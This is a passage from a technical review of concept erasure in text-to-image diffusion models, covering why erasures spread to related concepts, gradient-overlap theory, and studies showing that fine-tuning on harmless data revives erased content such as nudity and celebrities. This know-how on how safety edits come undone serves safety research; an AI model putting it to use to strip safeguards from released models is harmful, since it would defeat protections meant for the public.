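Wu and colleagues don't explain how similarity between pictures would cause an edit to spread, but the algebra from the previous section suggests one way. Most layers of the denoiser take their input from the half-formed image rather than directly from the prompt. A plain gradient step on one input to such a layer shifts the layer's output for another input in proportion to the dot product of the two inputs, as with text embeddings. If the model draws cats and dogs in similar ways, its internal features for the two are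 probably similar partway through generation, so an edit to "cat" would carry over to "dog" even if their text embeddings were far apart. Early in generation, when every latent is mostly noise, the features may be similar for nearly all prompts, which could explain why some of the change reaches trucks.

Shan and colleagues point out that image models often start with coarse features, such as a medium-sized animal, and only later refine them into a dog. They suggest that poisoning one concept might do lasting damage to coarse features that many others use, so that an attack on "fantasy art" slightly degrades all artwork. This is a hypothesis, since neither team compared the internal features of different concepts.

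### Can image similarity be separated from text similarity?

There is independent evidence that a model's images carry real information about meaning. Liu and Soatto (2024), in *Conjuring Semantic Similarity*, define the distance between two prompts by how differently they steer the denoiser:

d(p, q) = E ‖ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(p)) − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(q))‖²

Half of the noisy latents z_t come from generating an image for prompt p, and half from generating one for prompt q. At each step, the denoiser predicts the noise under both prompts, and the distance is the average squared difference between the predictions. Up to constants, this is the Jeffreys divergence between the two generation processes, a standard measure of how different two probability distributions are. The method also shows where the images differ. When the prompt for half-formed pictures of snow leopards was switched to "Bengal tiger",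 the spots turned into stripes.

Liu and Soatto tested the image-based measure on seven collections of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity in meaning. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, which was not trained to judge sentences, the measure's rank correlation with the human ratings averaged 65.4, where 100 is perfect agreement. Similarity between CLIP embeddings did only slightly better, at 67.0.

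The two measures differ more on single words. For a standard set of noun pairs, the text encoder's correlation with human ratings was 77.5 and the full image model's was 60.2. For verbs, the figures were 10.3 and −14.3. So the denoiser doesn't simply reproduce the text encoder's pattern of similarities, and the two explanations of spread can in principle lead to different predictions.

But the measures aren't fully independent. Liu and Soatto point out that the text encoder is a bottleneck, so two prompts with identical embeddings would lead to the same range of pictures. Prompts with very different embeddings can still lead to similar pictures, and such pairs would be the strongest evidence for the image view.

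Such pairs may be uncommon. *Investigating Prompt Engineering in Diffusion Models* (2022) compared prompts with different modifiers and found that the farther apart their CLIP text embeddings were, the more the images tended to differ perceptually. Distances from a separate sentence-embedding model matched the image differences less well, probably because the image model had been trained using CLIP. When text and image similarity rise and fall together, a ranking like Wu and colleagues' fits either explanation.

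Much of the work on erasure leaves open whether visual or semantic similarity causes the harm to other concepts. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) warns of harm to "visually or semantically adjacent categories". *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) counts a concept as related to the target if it is similar in either way. Including both kinds makes sense when the goal is to protect every concept at risk, but a test that groups them can't show which one causes the harm.

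### Things that look alike and things that go together

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) separates different kinds of relation. Its benchmark includes objects that look alike (such as cats and tigers), artists with similar styles, and pairs that often go together (such as "sun and moon"). The researchers chose the concepts with help from language models and an existing taxonomy, and people then checked them, so the groups reflect human categories rather than measured distances.

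They applied five erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to check whether the model could still draw concepts related to the erased one. UCE is the closed-form method of Gandikota and colleagues, and the other four involve training. The percentages are the share of images that CLIP recognised correctly:

| Erasure method | Objects that look alike | Artists with similar styles | Habitual pairs |
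|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

Accuracy fell about as much for habitual pairs as for look-alikes. With ESD, for example, it fell by 17.9 percentage points for the pairs and 19.1 for the look-alikes. With Receler, it fell considerably more for the pairs. These results are some of the best support for the idea that association matters as well as appearance, although the sun and the moon, one of the pairs, also look somewhat alike. Phrases that often occur together may also be close in the text encoder, but Amara and colleagues did not measure this. The averages cover only related concepts, so some of the fall could be due to general damage to the model.

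Artists similar to the erased one lost the most under every method, which agrees with the Nightshade results for styles and painters. Erasing Degas, for instance, noticeably changed the style of pictures prompted with Mary Cassatt's name. Erasing "koala" also made models worse at drawing tree kangaroos, which look rather similar to koalas but have a quite different name.

Amara and colleagues also tried protecting some concepts while erasing "cat". Adding look-alikes such as the tiger and the panther to the protected set improved the images of related animals, while adding a house, an elephant and a boat did not prevent the distortions. This resembles what Wu and colleagues found with corrective training. Neither result shows that image similarity matters more than text similarity, because "tiger" is probably closer to "cat" than "boat" is by either measure.

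Neither kind of similarity explains the differences between the methods, because all five started from the same model and so had the same text embeddings and original pictures. How thoroughly each method erased its target explains some of the variation, but not all of it. After ESD erased an artist, CLIP still recognised the style in 15.1% of images, compared with 21.1% after UCE, so the two were about equally thorough. But accuracy for similar artists fell by 28.7 points with ESD and only 8.0 with UCE.

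## The case that overlap in the weights matters more than likeness between prompts

That gap between ESD and UCE must come from how each method changed the weights. On the weights view, training on one prompt changes the images for another to the extent that both prompts depend on the same weights in the same way. Similar prompts usually do, which is why likeness seems to matter, but they don't have to.

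### Two similarities multiplied together

The gradient of the loss on a prompt x, written ∇ℓ(x), lists how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. A training step on x with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(x). To a first approximation, the loss on another prompt x′ then changes by

Δℓ(x′) ≈ −η ∇ℓ(x)·∇ℓ(x′)

If the dot product is positive, training on x also improves the model on x′. If it is negative, the model gets worse on x′, and if it is zero, a small step doesn't change the model's performance on x′.

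For one linear layer, y = Wk, the dot product splits in two. The gradient with respect to W is g kᵀ for the first prompt, as before, and g′k′ᵀ for the second. The vector g, the gradient at the layer's output, is the layer's error signal. Multiplying these matrices entry by entry and adding up the results gives

Δℓ(x′) ≈ −η (k·k′)(g·g′)

The first factor is the similarity of the inputs, which also determines how much a closed-form edit spreads. The second is the similarity of the error signals, which measures whether the layer's output shifts in a direction that matters for the other prompt.

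Suppose all the vectors have length 1. A prompt with an input similarity of 0.9 to the trained one, but an error similarity of 0.1, has an overlap of 0.09. A more distant prompt, with an input similarity of 0.3 and an error similarity of 0.8, has an overlap of 0.24, so training affects it more than twice as much.

Overlap across a whole network is the sum of such products over every layer that training can change, so frozen layers contribute nothing. Two prompts can therefore overlap a lot if a developer trains one set of layers and hardly at all if they train another, even though the prompts' embeddings are the same in both cases. The sum also covers every pair of tokens or image patches, so even a shared opening such as "a photo of" adds something to the overlap.

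The same idea has a longer history outside image generation. *Better Supervisory Signals by Observing Learning Paths* (2022) derives it for classifiers, showing that training on one example changes the prediction for another by roughly the product of the step size, a normalising factor, a similarity matrix and the trained example's error. The similarity matrix, called the empirical neural tangent kernel, contains the dot products of the gradients of the network's outputs. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, compares this to a force, with the error supplying the push and the kernel determining how much of it reaches other examples.

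The approximation describes one small training step. Over a long run, the kernel can change as the network learns, and it stays nearly constant only in very wide networks trained with very small learning rates. Calculating the kernel also takes a lot of computation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses it to estimate how prompts influence each other in language models, but only for the first token of each answer, and with a further approximation so that the calculation fits in a GPU's memory.

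### Why similar prompts usually overlap

*Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective* (Charpiat, Girard and colleagues, 2021) proposes this kind of overlap as the definition of similarity. Two inputs are similar for a given network if changing the output for one would force a change in the output for the other. The paper compares gradients of the outputs rather than of the losses, because loss gradients at the end of training mostly reflect label noise. Using output gradients also makes sense for erasure, because a model that already draws wolves well has little loss left to reduce on "wolf", so the gradient of that loss could miss damage that the gradient of the output would show.

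For a simple network without shared weights, the overlap is a sum over the network's internal activations. Each term multiplies an activation's values for the two inputs, then weights the product by how much both outputs depend on the neurons that use that activation. Two prompts with nearly the same embedding produce nearly the same activations and sensitivities, so their overlap is large, which is why the text encoder view works as well as it does. For the same reason, the overlap is large for prompts that lead to similar partly denoised images.

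An exception is when similar prompts need opposite corrections. Suppose a developer wants the model to draw more women for "doctor" and more men for "nurse". The two prompts give the model similar inputs, but training on one may undo some of the training on the other because the desired changes are roughly opposite.

Dissimilar prompts can also overlap in the weights. Charpiat and colleagues prove that in a network without shared weights, two inputs with identical gradients must also have identical activations wherever those affect the output. That guarantee no longer holds when a network reuses its weights across an image, as denoisers do, because then only weighted sums of the activations have to match.

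### When an erased concept comes back

If gradients overlap, repairs should spread just as damage does. One sign of this is that Wu and colleagues' corrective training fixed concepts it did not include. A more worrying sign is resurgence, in which an erased concept returns after the model is later fine-tuned on other data.

In *Unstable Unlearning*, Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and three of them on version 2.1 as well. UCE uses only a closed-form edit, and MACE combines one with low-rank adapters. ESD, SDD and EraseDiff train the model, while SalUn and SHS first select the weights most involved in the target and then train those.

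The team tested four erasure tasks: 100 celebrities, the character Iron Man, three kinds of object (automobiles, ships and birds), and unsafe content such as violence and self-harm. After each erasure, they fine-tuned the model for 1,000 steps on harmless images of other things. For the celebrity task, they used 250 images of ten celebrities not on the erased list. The team mostly trained low-rank adapters, but for UCE they trained all the weights.

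These are the scores for the erased concepts on version 1.4, before and after fine-tuning. Each is the share of images in which a classifier detected the unwanted concept:

| Erasure method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.144 → 0.950 | 0.192 → 0.990 | 0.547 → 0.840 |
| SDD | 0.556 → 0.965 | 0.000 → 0.355 | not tested |
| SalUn | 0.363 → 0.939 | 0.831 → 0.913 | 0.840 → 0.872 |
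| SHS | 0.075 → 0.893 | 0.399 → 0.999 | 0.403 → 0.848 |
| EraseDiff | 0.000 → 0.693 | 0.002 → 0.995 | 0.317 → 0.876 |
| MACE | 0.042 → 0.391 | 0.045 → 0.033 | 0.275 → 0.319 |
| UCE | 0.001 → 0.004 | 0.023 → 0.030 | 0.649 → 0.670 |

Version 2.1 gave similar results for celebrities. Recognition rose from 0.291 to 0.929 after ESD and from 0.002 to 0.004 after UCE. Iron Man came back less often. The score rose most for EraseDiff, from 0 to 0.367, and stayed at 0 for UCE, but these figures come from only five prompts.

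Likeness between prompts can't explain the differences between rows, because every row used the same fine-tuning celebrities, whose names were the same distances from the erased names in the original text encoder. How thoroughly each method erased its target doesn't explain the differences either. EraseDiff and UCE both brought celebrity recognition to almost zero, but after fine-tuning it rose to 0.693 for EraseDiff and 0.004 for UCE. The fine-tuning method isn't the reason, since the UCE model was fine-tuned with the more invasive one. With low-rank adapters, Suriyakumar and colleagues found no resurgence after UCE.

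They suggest that UCE's erasures last because it maps each erased name directly to something more general, such as "a celebrity", using only the cross-attention weights. Another possible reason is that ESD tends to harm a concept's neighbours more than UCE does, which would leave later fine-tuning more to correct. After ESD erases 100 celebrities, the model probably draws the others worse too. Fine-tuning on those others then produces large errors, and correcting them may restore whatever the model uses to draw a particular person's face. No one has measured the gradients in these models, so this second explanation is a guess.

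UCE's good record is also less convincing because the method barely suppressed unsafe content in the first place. Its score was still 0.649 after erasure, so fine-tuning had little to undo.

Sometimes an erased object appeared when the prompt asked for something else. After one round of fine-tuning, a prompt for an airplane, which had not been erased, produced an automobile, which had. Suriyakumar and colleagues counted the prompts where this happened after fine-tuning but not before. The highest rate was 0.77%, or about 15 of 2,000 prompts, for SDD with five erased objects. It also happened with ESD, MACE and UCE, but never with SalUn, SHS or EraseDiff. Its absence in those three methods makes classifier mistakes a less likely explanation, though with so few cases it is hard to be sure. If the cases are real, fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept even in images for prompts that don't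 ask for it.

### How unrelated was the data?

Suriyakumar and colleagues took their fine-tuning data from the same domain as the concepts they had erased, although they describe it as seemingly unrelated. They fine-tuned on other celebrities after erasing celebrities, and on characters such as Gandalf and Spongebob after erasing Iron Man. Some fine-tuning prompts and test prompts also shared the wording "A portrait of" followed by a name. The celebrity experiment therefore shows that training on close neighbours can revive a concept, which all three explanations of spread would predict.

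The object experiment is stronger evidence. The erased objects were automobiles, ships and birds, and the fine-tuning images showed subjects such as trout, lobsters, roses and oak trees. The prompts still shared the words "a photo of the", but a lobster is not much like a ship. Recognition of the erased objects nonetheless rose to 0.990 after ESD and 0.995 after EraseDiff.

The source of the images complicates this. Suriyakumar and colleagues used a model to generate the celebrity images, and perhaps the other images too. If that model was the original Stable Diffusion, fine-tuning on its output would move the weights back towards their original values, whatever the images showed.

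### What the linear model proves

Suriyakumar and colleagues also offer a theory of resurgence, based on a denoiser that consists of a single matrix W. The denoiser takes a noisy image, x_t = √α_t x₀ + √(1−α_t) ε, where α_t falls from near 1 to near 0 as the noise increases, and predicts the noise as W x_t. This model has no prompt, so it can't show how one prompt affects another.

The erased concept occupies a set of directions C, and the fine-tuning gradients span another set, S. Let P_C and P_S be the projections onto them, which keep only the part of a vector that lies in C or S. Erasure is perfect if P_C W = 0. The first bound concerns the part of the fine-tuning gradient that lies in C:

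‖P_C ∇L‖ ≥ 2√(1−α_t) √γ, where γ = λ_min(P_S P_C P_S)

Here λ_min means the smallest eigenvalue. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some resurgence is inevitable whenever S and C overlap at all.

The bound doesn't support that conclusion, because γ measures how much C overlaps with the direction in S that overlaps with it least. Suppose C is the first axis of a three-dimensional space and S is the plane through the first two axes. S contains all of C, but it also contains the second axis, which is perpendicular to C. So γ is zero, and the bound guarantees only that the gradient in C is at least zero. The same happens whenever S has more dimensions than C. Taken literally, the formula gives zero in even more cases, since any direction outside S also counts as an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero.

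One can instead calculate the gradient exactly. If Σ_t is the covariance of the noisy images, then

∇L = 2WΣ_t − 2√(1−α_t) I, so P_C ∇L = −2√(1−α_t) P_C when P_C W = 0

Neither S nor the fine-tuning images appear in the result. The gradient in C is nonzero whenever there is noise, and it is the same whether or not the images resemble the erased concept. The first bound is therefore true, but the overlap in it does not contribute to the result.

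A matrix with P_C W = 0 never predicts any noise in the erased directions, but the noisy images always contain some, so training on any data will correct this error and make the weights grow back. The weights can grow back without the concept returning. If the fine-tuning images don't vary in the directions of C, the best possible W treats everything there as noise and removes it, so the finished picture contains nothing in those directions.

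The second bound concerns how far the weights move:

‖P_C ΔW‖ ≥ 2√(1−α_t) √γ / (α_t λ_C + 1 − α_t)

where λ_C is the largest variance of the fine-tuning images within C. The paper states it for any update in C, but an arbitrarily small update would violate it whenever γ is above zero. The proof covers a single step of the ideal length.

The idea is still useful when the exact gradient replaces the first bound. If α_t is 0.5 and C has one dimension, the ideal step has length 0.71 when the fine-tuning images have a variance of 1 in that direction, and 1.41 when they have none. The weights move further when the data contain less of the erased concept, because less in the data holds them in place. If this movement predicted resurgence, data more distant from the erased concept would be more dangerous.

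### Fine-tuning on Pokémon, Naruto and Danbooru

The data so far suggest the opposite. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) suppressed nudity in Stable Diffusion 1.4, then fine-tuned the model on one of three sets of cartoon images. The Pokémon set contains no people, while the Naruto set, from a manga series, does. The third set, from the website Danbooru, shows people in images the team chose because they were borderline between safe and unsafe. None of the sets contains overt nudity, and the captions contain no harmful words.

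They then used prompts that tend to produce nudity and counted the percentage of images with exposed body parts:

| Model and type of training | Before fine-tuning | Pokémon | Naruto | Danbooru |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 56.5 | 47.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 |
| ESD, all weights | 11.5 | 17.8 | 24.3 | 40.0 |
| ESD, low-rank adapters | 4.5 | 12.0 | 14.0 | 25.3 |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3 | 14.8 | 21.8 | 37.8 |
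| SDD, low-rank adapters | 3.7 | 21.3 | 27.5 | 38.5 |

In each safety-tuned model, the closer the fine-tuning pictures were to the erased content, the more of that content returned. This ordering rests on human judgement, and Kim and colleagues did not measure text or image distances. Still, likeness clearly affects how much safety a model loses, though a model can lose some without it, since even pictures without people brought back some nudity. The pictures can't have taught the model nudity, because the original model produced less of it after the same fine-tuning.

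The nudity also returned early, before the model had learned much of the cartoon style. Kim and colleagues suggest that the weights first drift back towards their state before safety tuning, and only then adapt to the new pictures.

Their proposed remedy doubles as a test of the weights view. Normally, a user trains a fine-tuning adapter on top of a model that already includes the safety adapter:

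W = W₀ + ΔW_safe + ΔW_ft

Kim and colleagues instead removed the safety adapter, trained the fine-tuning adapter on the original model, and then added both. The pictures and captions were the same, but the ESD model now produced nudity in 2.5% of images after fine-tuning on Pokémon, 7.3% after Naruto and 8.5% after Danbooru. The SDD model produced it in 1.5%, 1.5% and 2.3%, all lower than before fine-tuning.

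Likeness between prompts or pictures can't explain this, because neither had changed. Only the model that produced the error signals had. With the safety adapter in place, part of the error on a cartoon picture presumably comes from the suppression, so reducing the error weakens the suppression. Without the safety adapter, that part of the error doesn't arise. Consistent with this, subtracting an ordinary fine-tuning adapter from the original model made it produce somewhat less nudity, as if the adapter had partly learned the reverse of the safety tuning.

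Kim and colleagues also fine-tuned FLUX.1 on Pokémon pictures. When the prompt asked for artists' signatures, 3% of the model's images contained them before fine-tuning and 25% did afterwards, although none of the Pokémon pictures was signed. Kim and colleagues interpret this as the return of something that FLUX's developers had suppressed. That is plausible, but the developers have not published how they trained or aligned the model.

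### Ordinary photographs, other languages and medical scans

In *SPQR*, Alam, Saadi and colleagues (2025) used a wider range of data. They applied eleven safety methods to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and fine-tuned each resulting model on about 5,000 harmless image-text pairs of one kind. The general set came from MSCOCO. Other sets paired MSCOCO images with captions in Arabic, Spanish, French or Hindi, while one contained artistic pictures and another medical scans.

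The paper's robustness score is R = 1/(1 + exp(Δh)), where Δh is the rise in harmfulness after fine-tuning. A score of 0.5 means no change, and a higher score means the model became safer. The score is easy to misread because the paper's discussion treats every value below 1 as a loss of safety.

The numbers are also hard to reconcile with the formula. SalUn's safety score of 0.998 means a harmfulness of 0.2 on a scale of 100. Harmfulness can then fall by at most 0.2, so robustness should be at most 0.55, but the benchmark gives SalUn 0.726 on the general data. Unless the two scores come from different prompts, the calculation differs somehow from the description. The scores are more useful for comparing conditions than for judging how much safety a model lost.

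| Safety method | General | Other languages (average) | Artistic | Medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RECE | 0.980 | 0.740 | 0.769 | 0.941 |
| UCE | 0.942 | 0.571 | 0.742 | 0.951 |
| ESD | 0.684 | 0.291 | 0.606 | 0.697 |
| MACE | 0.657 | 0.756 | 0.852 | 0.786 |
| STEREO | 0.383 | 0.340 | 0.691 | 0.960 |
| FMN | 0.149 | 0.259 | 0.332 | 0.338 |

Medical scans look nothing like the harmful content in the tests, and ten of the eleven methods scored higher after fine-tuning on scans than after fine-tuning on general photographs. This fits the pattern in the cartoon experiments.

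The results for other languages are harder to explain with the text encoder view. Nine of the eleven methods scored lower on average with translated captions, even though the images were of the same kind as in the general set and the harmful test prompts did not change. If closeness between prompts determined the damage, translating the captions out of English should have reduced it, or at least not increased it. The weights view could explain the result. CLIP's text encoder learned mostly from English, so the model probably makes larger errors on Arabic or Hindi captions, and larger errors cause larger changes to the weights. Alam and colleagues did not test this explanation.

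They did vary which weights they trained. UCE edits only the cross-attention layers, and its score was 0.942 when they trained the whole denoiser but 0.786 when they trained only those layers, even though the second run was shorter. We would expect this if fine-tuning undoes an edit most easily by changing the weights that hold it. But Suriyakumar and colleagues made a similar comparison for celebrities and found almost no resurgence after UCE either way.

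The size of the adapter also mattered. As the rank rose from 4 to 16, ESD's score on Stable Diffusion 1.5 fell from 0.981 to 0.867 and UCE's from 0.923 to 0.671. A larger adapter can change the output in more directions, so it is more likely to interfere with the safety edit. Alam and colleagues conclude that low-rank fine-tuning is generally safer, but this depends on the set-up. Low-rank training brought back a good deal of nudity in Kim and colleagues' ESD models and almost every celebrity in Suriyakumar and colleagues' models.

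### When the edit and the fine-tuning use different weights

Fine-tuning can undo an edit without changing the weights that were edited. In *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) used UCE to suppress unsafe content in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then fine-tuned the model on Naruto pictures with low-rank adapters in the text encoder only, which left the matrices that UCE had edited unchanged. People judged 11 of 50 test images unsafe after fine-tuning, compared with 2 before it and 10 in the original model.

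This result is consistent with the gradient account. UCE's matrices suit only the embeddings that the old text encoder produced, so they no longer fit once training changes the encoder. The effect depends on whether the prompts overlap in the weights being trained, regardless of which weights the earlier edit changed.

Training all the weights raised the unsafe count from 2 to 8, but the two counts aren't directly comparable because Stable Diffusion's built-in filter blacked out seven of the edited model's images before fine-tuning and none afterward. Some of the eight may be images that the filter would have hidden before. The number of images judged safe also rose, from 36 to 39.

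He and colleagues saw a smaller effect on FLUX.1. Out of 50 images, the original model produced 11 unsafe ones, the edited model 3, and the edited and fine-tuned model 7. The difference of four between the last two could easily be due to chance. In *SPQR*, FLUX scored nearly the same as Stable Diffusion 1.5, with ESD at 0.682 on general data and UCE at 0.910, so the newer design doesn't seem to remove the problem.

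He and colleagues recommend UCE over ReFACT, a method that edits the text encoder, for edits that need to last. But they tested UCE on gender balance and unsafe content, and ReFACT on changing how objects and people look, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the task.

### Releasing a safety-tuned model for others to fine-tune

Safety scores measured at release don't predict how a model will behave after fine-tuning, so a developer can't rely on them. EraseDiff brought the scores for erased celebrities down to zero, but fine-tuning on 250 harmless images reversed most of that reduction. Checking the user's data for unsafe content wouldn't have helped, because none of these datasets contained the erased concepts that came back. Before release, the developer has to fine-tune the model with different data and different sets of trainable weights, and test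 it again each time.

Users are unlikely to notice the problem on their own, because the fine-tuning can succeed by the usual measures. In *SPQR*, FID improved after general fine-tuning for all eleven methods, and prompt matching got no worse for any of them.

A company that fine-tunes models on its own servers has the most control, because it can remove the safety adapter, train on the customer's images and then put the adapter back, as Kim and colleagues did. It can also repeat the safety tuning afterwards. When Alam and colleagues tried this, RECE regained 86% of its original safety level, ESD 81% and FMN 60%.

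A developer who publishes the weights can offer the safety adapter as a separate file, with instructions to train without it and add it afterwards. Users who skip the last step get a model with no safety tuning. If the developer builds the safety tuning into the weights instead, users don't have to add it, but ordinary fine-tuning may gradually undo it. Closed-form edits were the most durable in these tests, particularly for names, but UCE's score of 0.649 for unsafe content shows that an edit can survive fine-tuning and still be weak.

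## Which measure of similarity predicts the damage?

A developer can't check every concept before releasing an edited model, so it would help to know which ones are most at risk. Each explanation of spread suggests a way to rank them: by the distance between text embeddings, the similarity between images the original model generates, or the overlap between gradients. Several teams have erased one concept and then measured the effect on many others, and their results can be used to test these rankings. Because they didn't measure gradients, their evidence about gradient overlap is indirect.

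### Twenty-five concepts, erased one at a time

Bui and colleagues sorted 25 concepts from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Each group has one anchor concept and four related ones. In the vehicle group, for example, the anchor is the garbage truck, and the related concepts are the moving van, fire engine, ambulance and school bus. The team erased each concept in turn by training Stable Diffusion to treat its name like an empty prompt. After each erasure, they checked whether the classifier's top five guesses for images of each of the 25 concepts included the right one.

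If G₀(c) is the detection rate for concept c in the original model and G_e(c) is the rate after erasing concept e, the damage to c is

Δ(e, c) = G₀(c) − G_e(c)

Bui and colleagues treat these numbers as a graph, with an arrow of strength Δ(e, c) from each erased concept to each affected one. Most of the strong arrows connect concepts in the same group. When they also erased "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh", "gun" and "nudity", which belong to none of the groups, nearly all 25 concepts changed little. They call this pattern locality and later used it to design an erasure method, Adaptive Guided Erasure.

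The groups used to test locality already reflect likeness between generated pictures. The original model generated 500 pictures of each anchor, and the anchor's relatives were picked from the labels that a classifier, ResNet-50, most often listed among its top ten guesses. For the English springer pictures, "Clumber spaniel" was in the top ten 315 times and "Border collie" 39 times. The locality result therefore shows that this kind of likeness predicts damage. Text distance might predict it equally well, since spaniels probably have similar text embeddings too.

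Scoring by the classifier's top five guesses also makes the damage look more local than it is, because a somewhat degraded picture of a church can still have "church" among the top five. When Bui and colleagues scored by the top guess alone or by the classifier's confidence, they also found weak effects on distant concepts, so damage seems to fade with distance rather than stop at the edge of a group.

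A larger experiment in the same study shows how poorly human categories can predict damage. The team erased all 25 concepts at once with ESD, then tested 25 concepts chosen for their similarity to the erased ones and 50 others. Average detection fell from 97.6% to 61.2% for the similar concepts and from 96.3% to 77.5% for the rest. But the damage varied widely among the similar concepts. Detection of instruments such as the guitar and cello fell from 98.8% to 33.4%, while that of the Chihuahua, Tibetan mastiff, red fox, white wolf and hyena fell only from 100% to 94.4%, even though the team had erased five breeds of dog. Detection of furniture, which was supposed to be unrelated, fell from 96.8% to 64.6%. Twenty of the 25 erased concepts were man-made, so the combined effect of erasing many moderately similar concepts may explain the drop for furniture.

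The number of concepts erased at once can outweigh any effect of similarity. When Gandikota and colleagues used UCE to erase one class at a time, it did no measurable harm to other classes. Bui and colleagues used it to erase five classes at once, and detection of five others fell from 97.6% to 49.5%. When they erased 25 concepts at once, detection of the remaining concepts fell to 0.1%, regardless of how similar they were to the erased ones.

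### Concepts the model drew poorly to begin with

Scores for "bell cote" and "oboe", the two exceptions to locality, fell even when the team erased "Taylor Swift". By the stricter top-guess score, "oboe" fell by more than 30 percentage points whichever concept the team erased. No measure of similarity would place an oboe close to all the erased concepts, which include a spaniel, a church, a gun and a pop singer.

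These were the two concepts that the original model drew least reliably. One of its failed oboe pictures shows a man and no instrument. The same loss of quality can lower the recognition rate more for a concept that the model already draws unreliably. Suppose the quality of each concept's pictures follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier recognises a picture when its quality is above zero. A concept with an average quality of 2 is recognised 97.7% of the time, and one with an average of 0.25 is recognised 59.9% of the time. If an edit lowers both averages by 0.5, the first rate falls by about 4 points to 93.3%, and the second by about 20 points to 40.1%.

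When Bui and colleagues repeated the experiment on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the fragile concepts were "bell cote" and "projector", again the ones with low detection rates before any erasure. "Oboe" no longer stood out, so its fragility came from how well a particular model had learned it. A concept's detection rate before erasure is therefore a useful warning sign for developers, since it is easy to measure and requires no theory of similarity.

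### Does asymmetry count against similarity?

Erasing one concept can harm a second much more than erasing the second harms the first. Distance is the same in both directions, so distance alone can't explain the asymmetry.

Damage also depends on how large the edit is and how much change the affected concept can tolerate. In the closed-form solution from earlier, an edit shifts another concept by a fraction of r, the shift the editor wants for the erased concept. Swapping the two concepts leaves the numerator of that fraction, kᵀM⁻¹k′, unchanged but changes r. Suppose both embeddings have length 1, their cosine similarity is 0.9 and M is 0.25 times the identity. Erasing either concept then shifts the other by 0.72r. If erasing "English springer" requires an r of length 10 and erasing "Border collie" requires one of length 5, the first edit shifts the collie by 7.2 and the second shifts the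 springer by 3.6. Unequal embedding lengths can add to the difference by making the denominator change too.

Bui and colleagues fine-tuned their models, so this formula doesn't apply exactly, but the weights view has the same structure. The kernel that determines how much an update affects another concept is symmetric, while the error that drives the update comes from the concept being trained. All three explanations therefore have a symmetric part, and asymmetry doesn't favour any of them. But because of the asymmetry, a developer can't rank concepts across different erasures by distance alone.

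A stricter check is possible. Suppose each effect is the product of three numbers: the size of the edit, a symmetric similarity, and the sensitivity of the affected concept. For any three concepts A, B and C, it follows that

Δ(A,B) × Δ(B,C) × Δ(C,A) = Δ(B,A) × Δ(C,B) × Δ(A,C)

Both products contain the same three sizes, three similarities and three sensitivities. If the products differed consistently, influence itself would depend on direction, and a symmetric similarity could not explain that. For this check, Δ would have to be a continuous measure of change in the pictures, because detection rates flatten out near 0% and 100%.

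### Text distance across 5,056 prompts

Saha and colleagues did measure text distance. Their benchmark, Side Effect Evaluation, combines 79 everyday objects with a size, colour and material. Each attribute has three possible values or can be left out, which gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 prompts per object, from "car" to "small red wooden car". They generated four images for each of the 5,056 prompts and scored each prompt's closeness to the erased concept by the cosine similarity of the CLIP text embeddings and by edit distance, the number of attributes to add, remove or swap to turn one prompt into the other.

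By both measures, the model was less accurate on the concepts it should have kept when they were closer to the erased one. Erasing "cup", for example, made the model much worse at drawing wine glasses. CLIP recognised a wine glass in 91.2% of the original model's images, but in only 47.4% after UCE erased "cup", 45.1% after RECE, 43.3% after MACE and 41.5% after SPM, a method that adds small adapters to the model. The figures from three models that answer questions about images were within two points of these.

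But the damage also spread to the kept prompts, most of which describe objects that have little to do with the erased one. Average accuracy on the kept prompts ended up between 53% and 68%, depending on the method and the judge. With UCE, they lost about 25 points on average, more than half of what "wine glass" lost.

Some of the damage spread between objects that few people would connect. After the team erased "green broccoli", all the methods shown failed to draw a green handbag, and after they erased "large bed", the methods failed on a red clock. The shared word may explain the handbag. CLIP's text encoder processes text from left to right, so the vector for "green" is the same in "an image of a green broccoli" and "an image of a green handbag". If the edit changes how the model processes that vector, it does so in both prompts. Each colour appears in a quarter of the benchmark's prompts,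 so damage that spreads through adjectives could affect many of them. "Large bed" and "red clock" share no word. Beds and clocks might appear together in pictures of bedrooms, or this could be one of the failures that a search through thousands of prompts is bound to find.

Another side effect depends on which objects appear together in a prompt. When Saha and colleagues prompted for an erased object with some attribute alongside a kept object, the attribute often moved to the kept one. After they erased "bench", a prompt for a wooden bench and a bird produced a wooden bird. As measured with CLIP, the attribute was on the wrong object in 35% of the original model's images and in 52% to 61% after erasure. A similarity score for "bench" and "bird" could not predict this, because the bird changes only when the prompt also includes the bench.

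### What CLIP counts as close to a garbage truck

CLIP text similarity predicts damage on average, as Saha and colleagues' trend shows, but it can be badly wrong for individual concepts. In *Erasing Undesirable Concepts in Diffusion Models with Adversarial Preservation*, Bui, Vuong and colleagues (2024) erased "garbage truck" from Stable Diffusion 1.4. They measured how well images of several other concepts matched their prompts before and after the erasure, using 200 images per concept. The match worsened markedly for "boat", "car" and "bus" but hardly changed for "women" or "bamboo".

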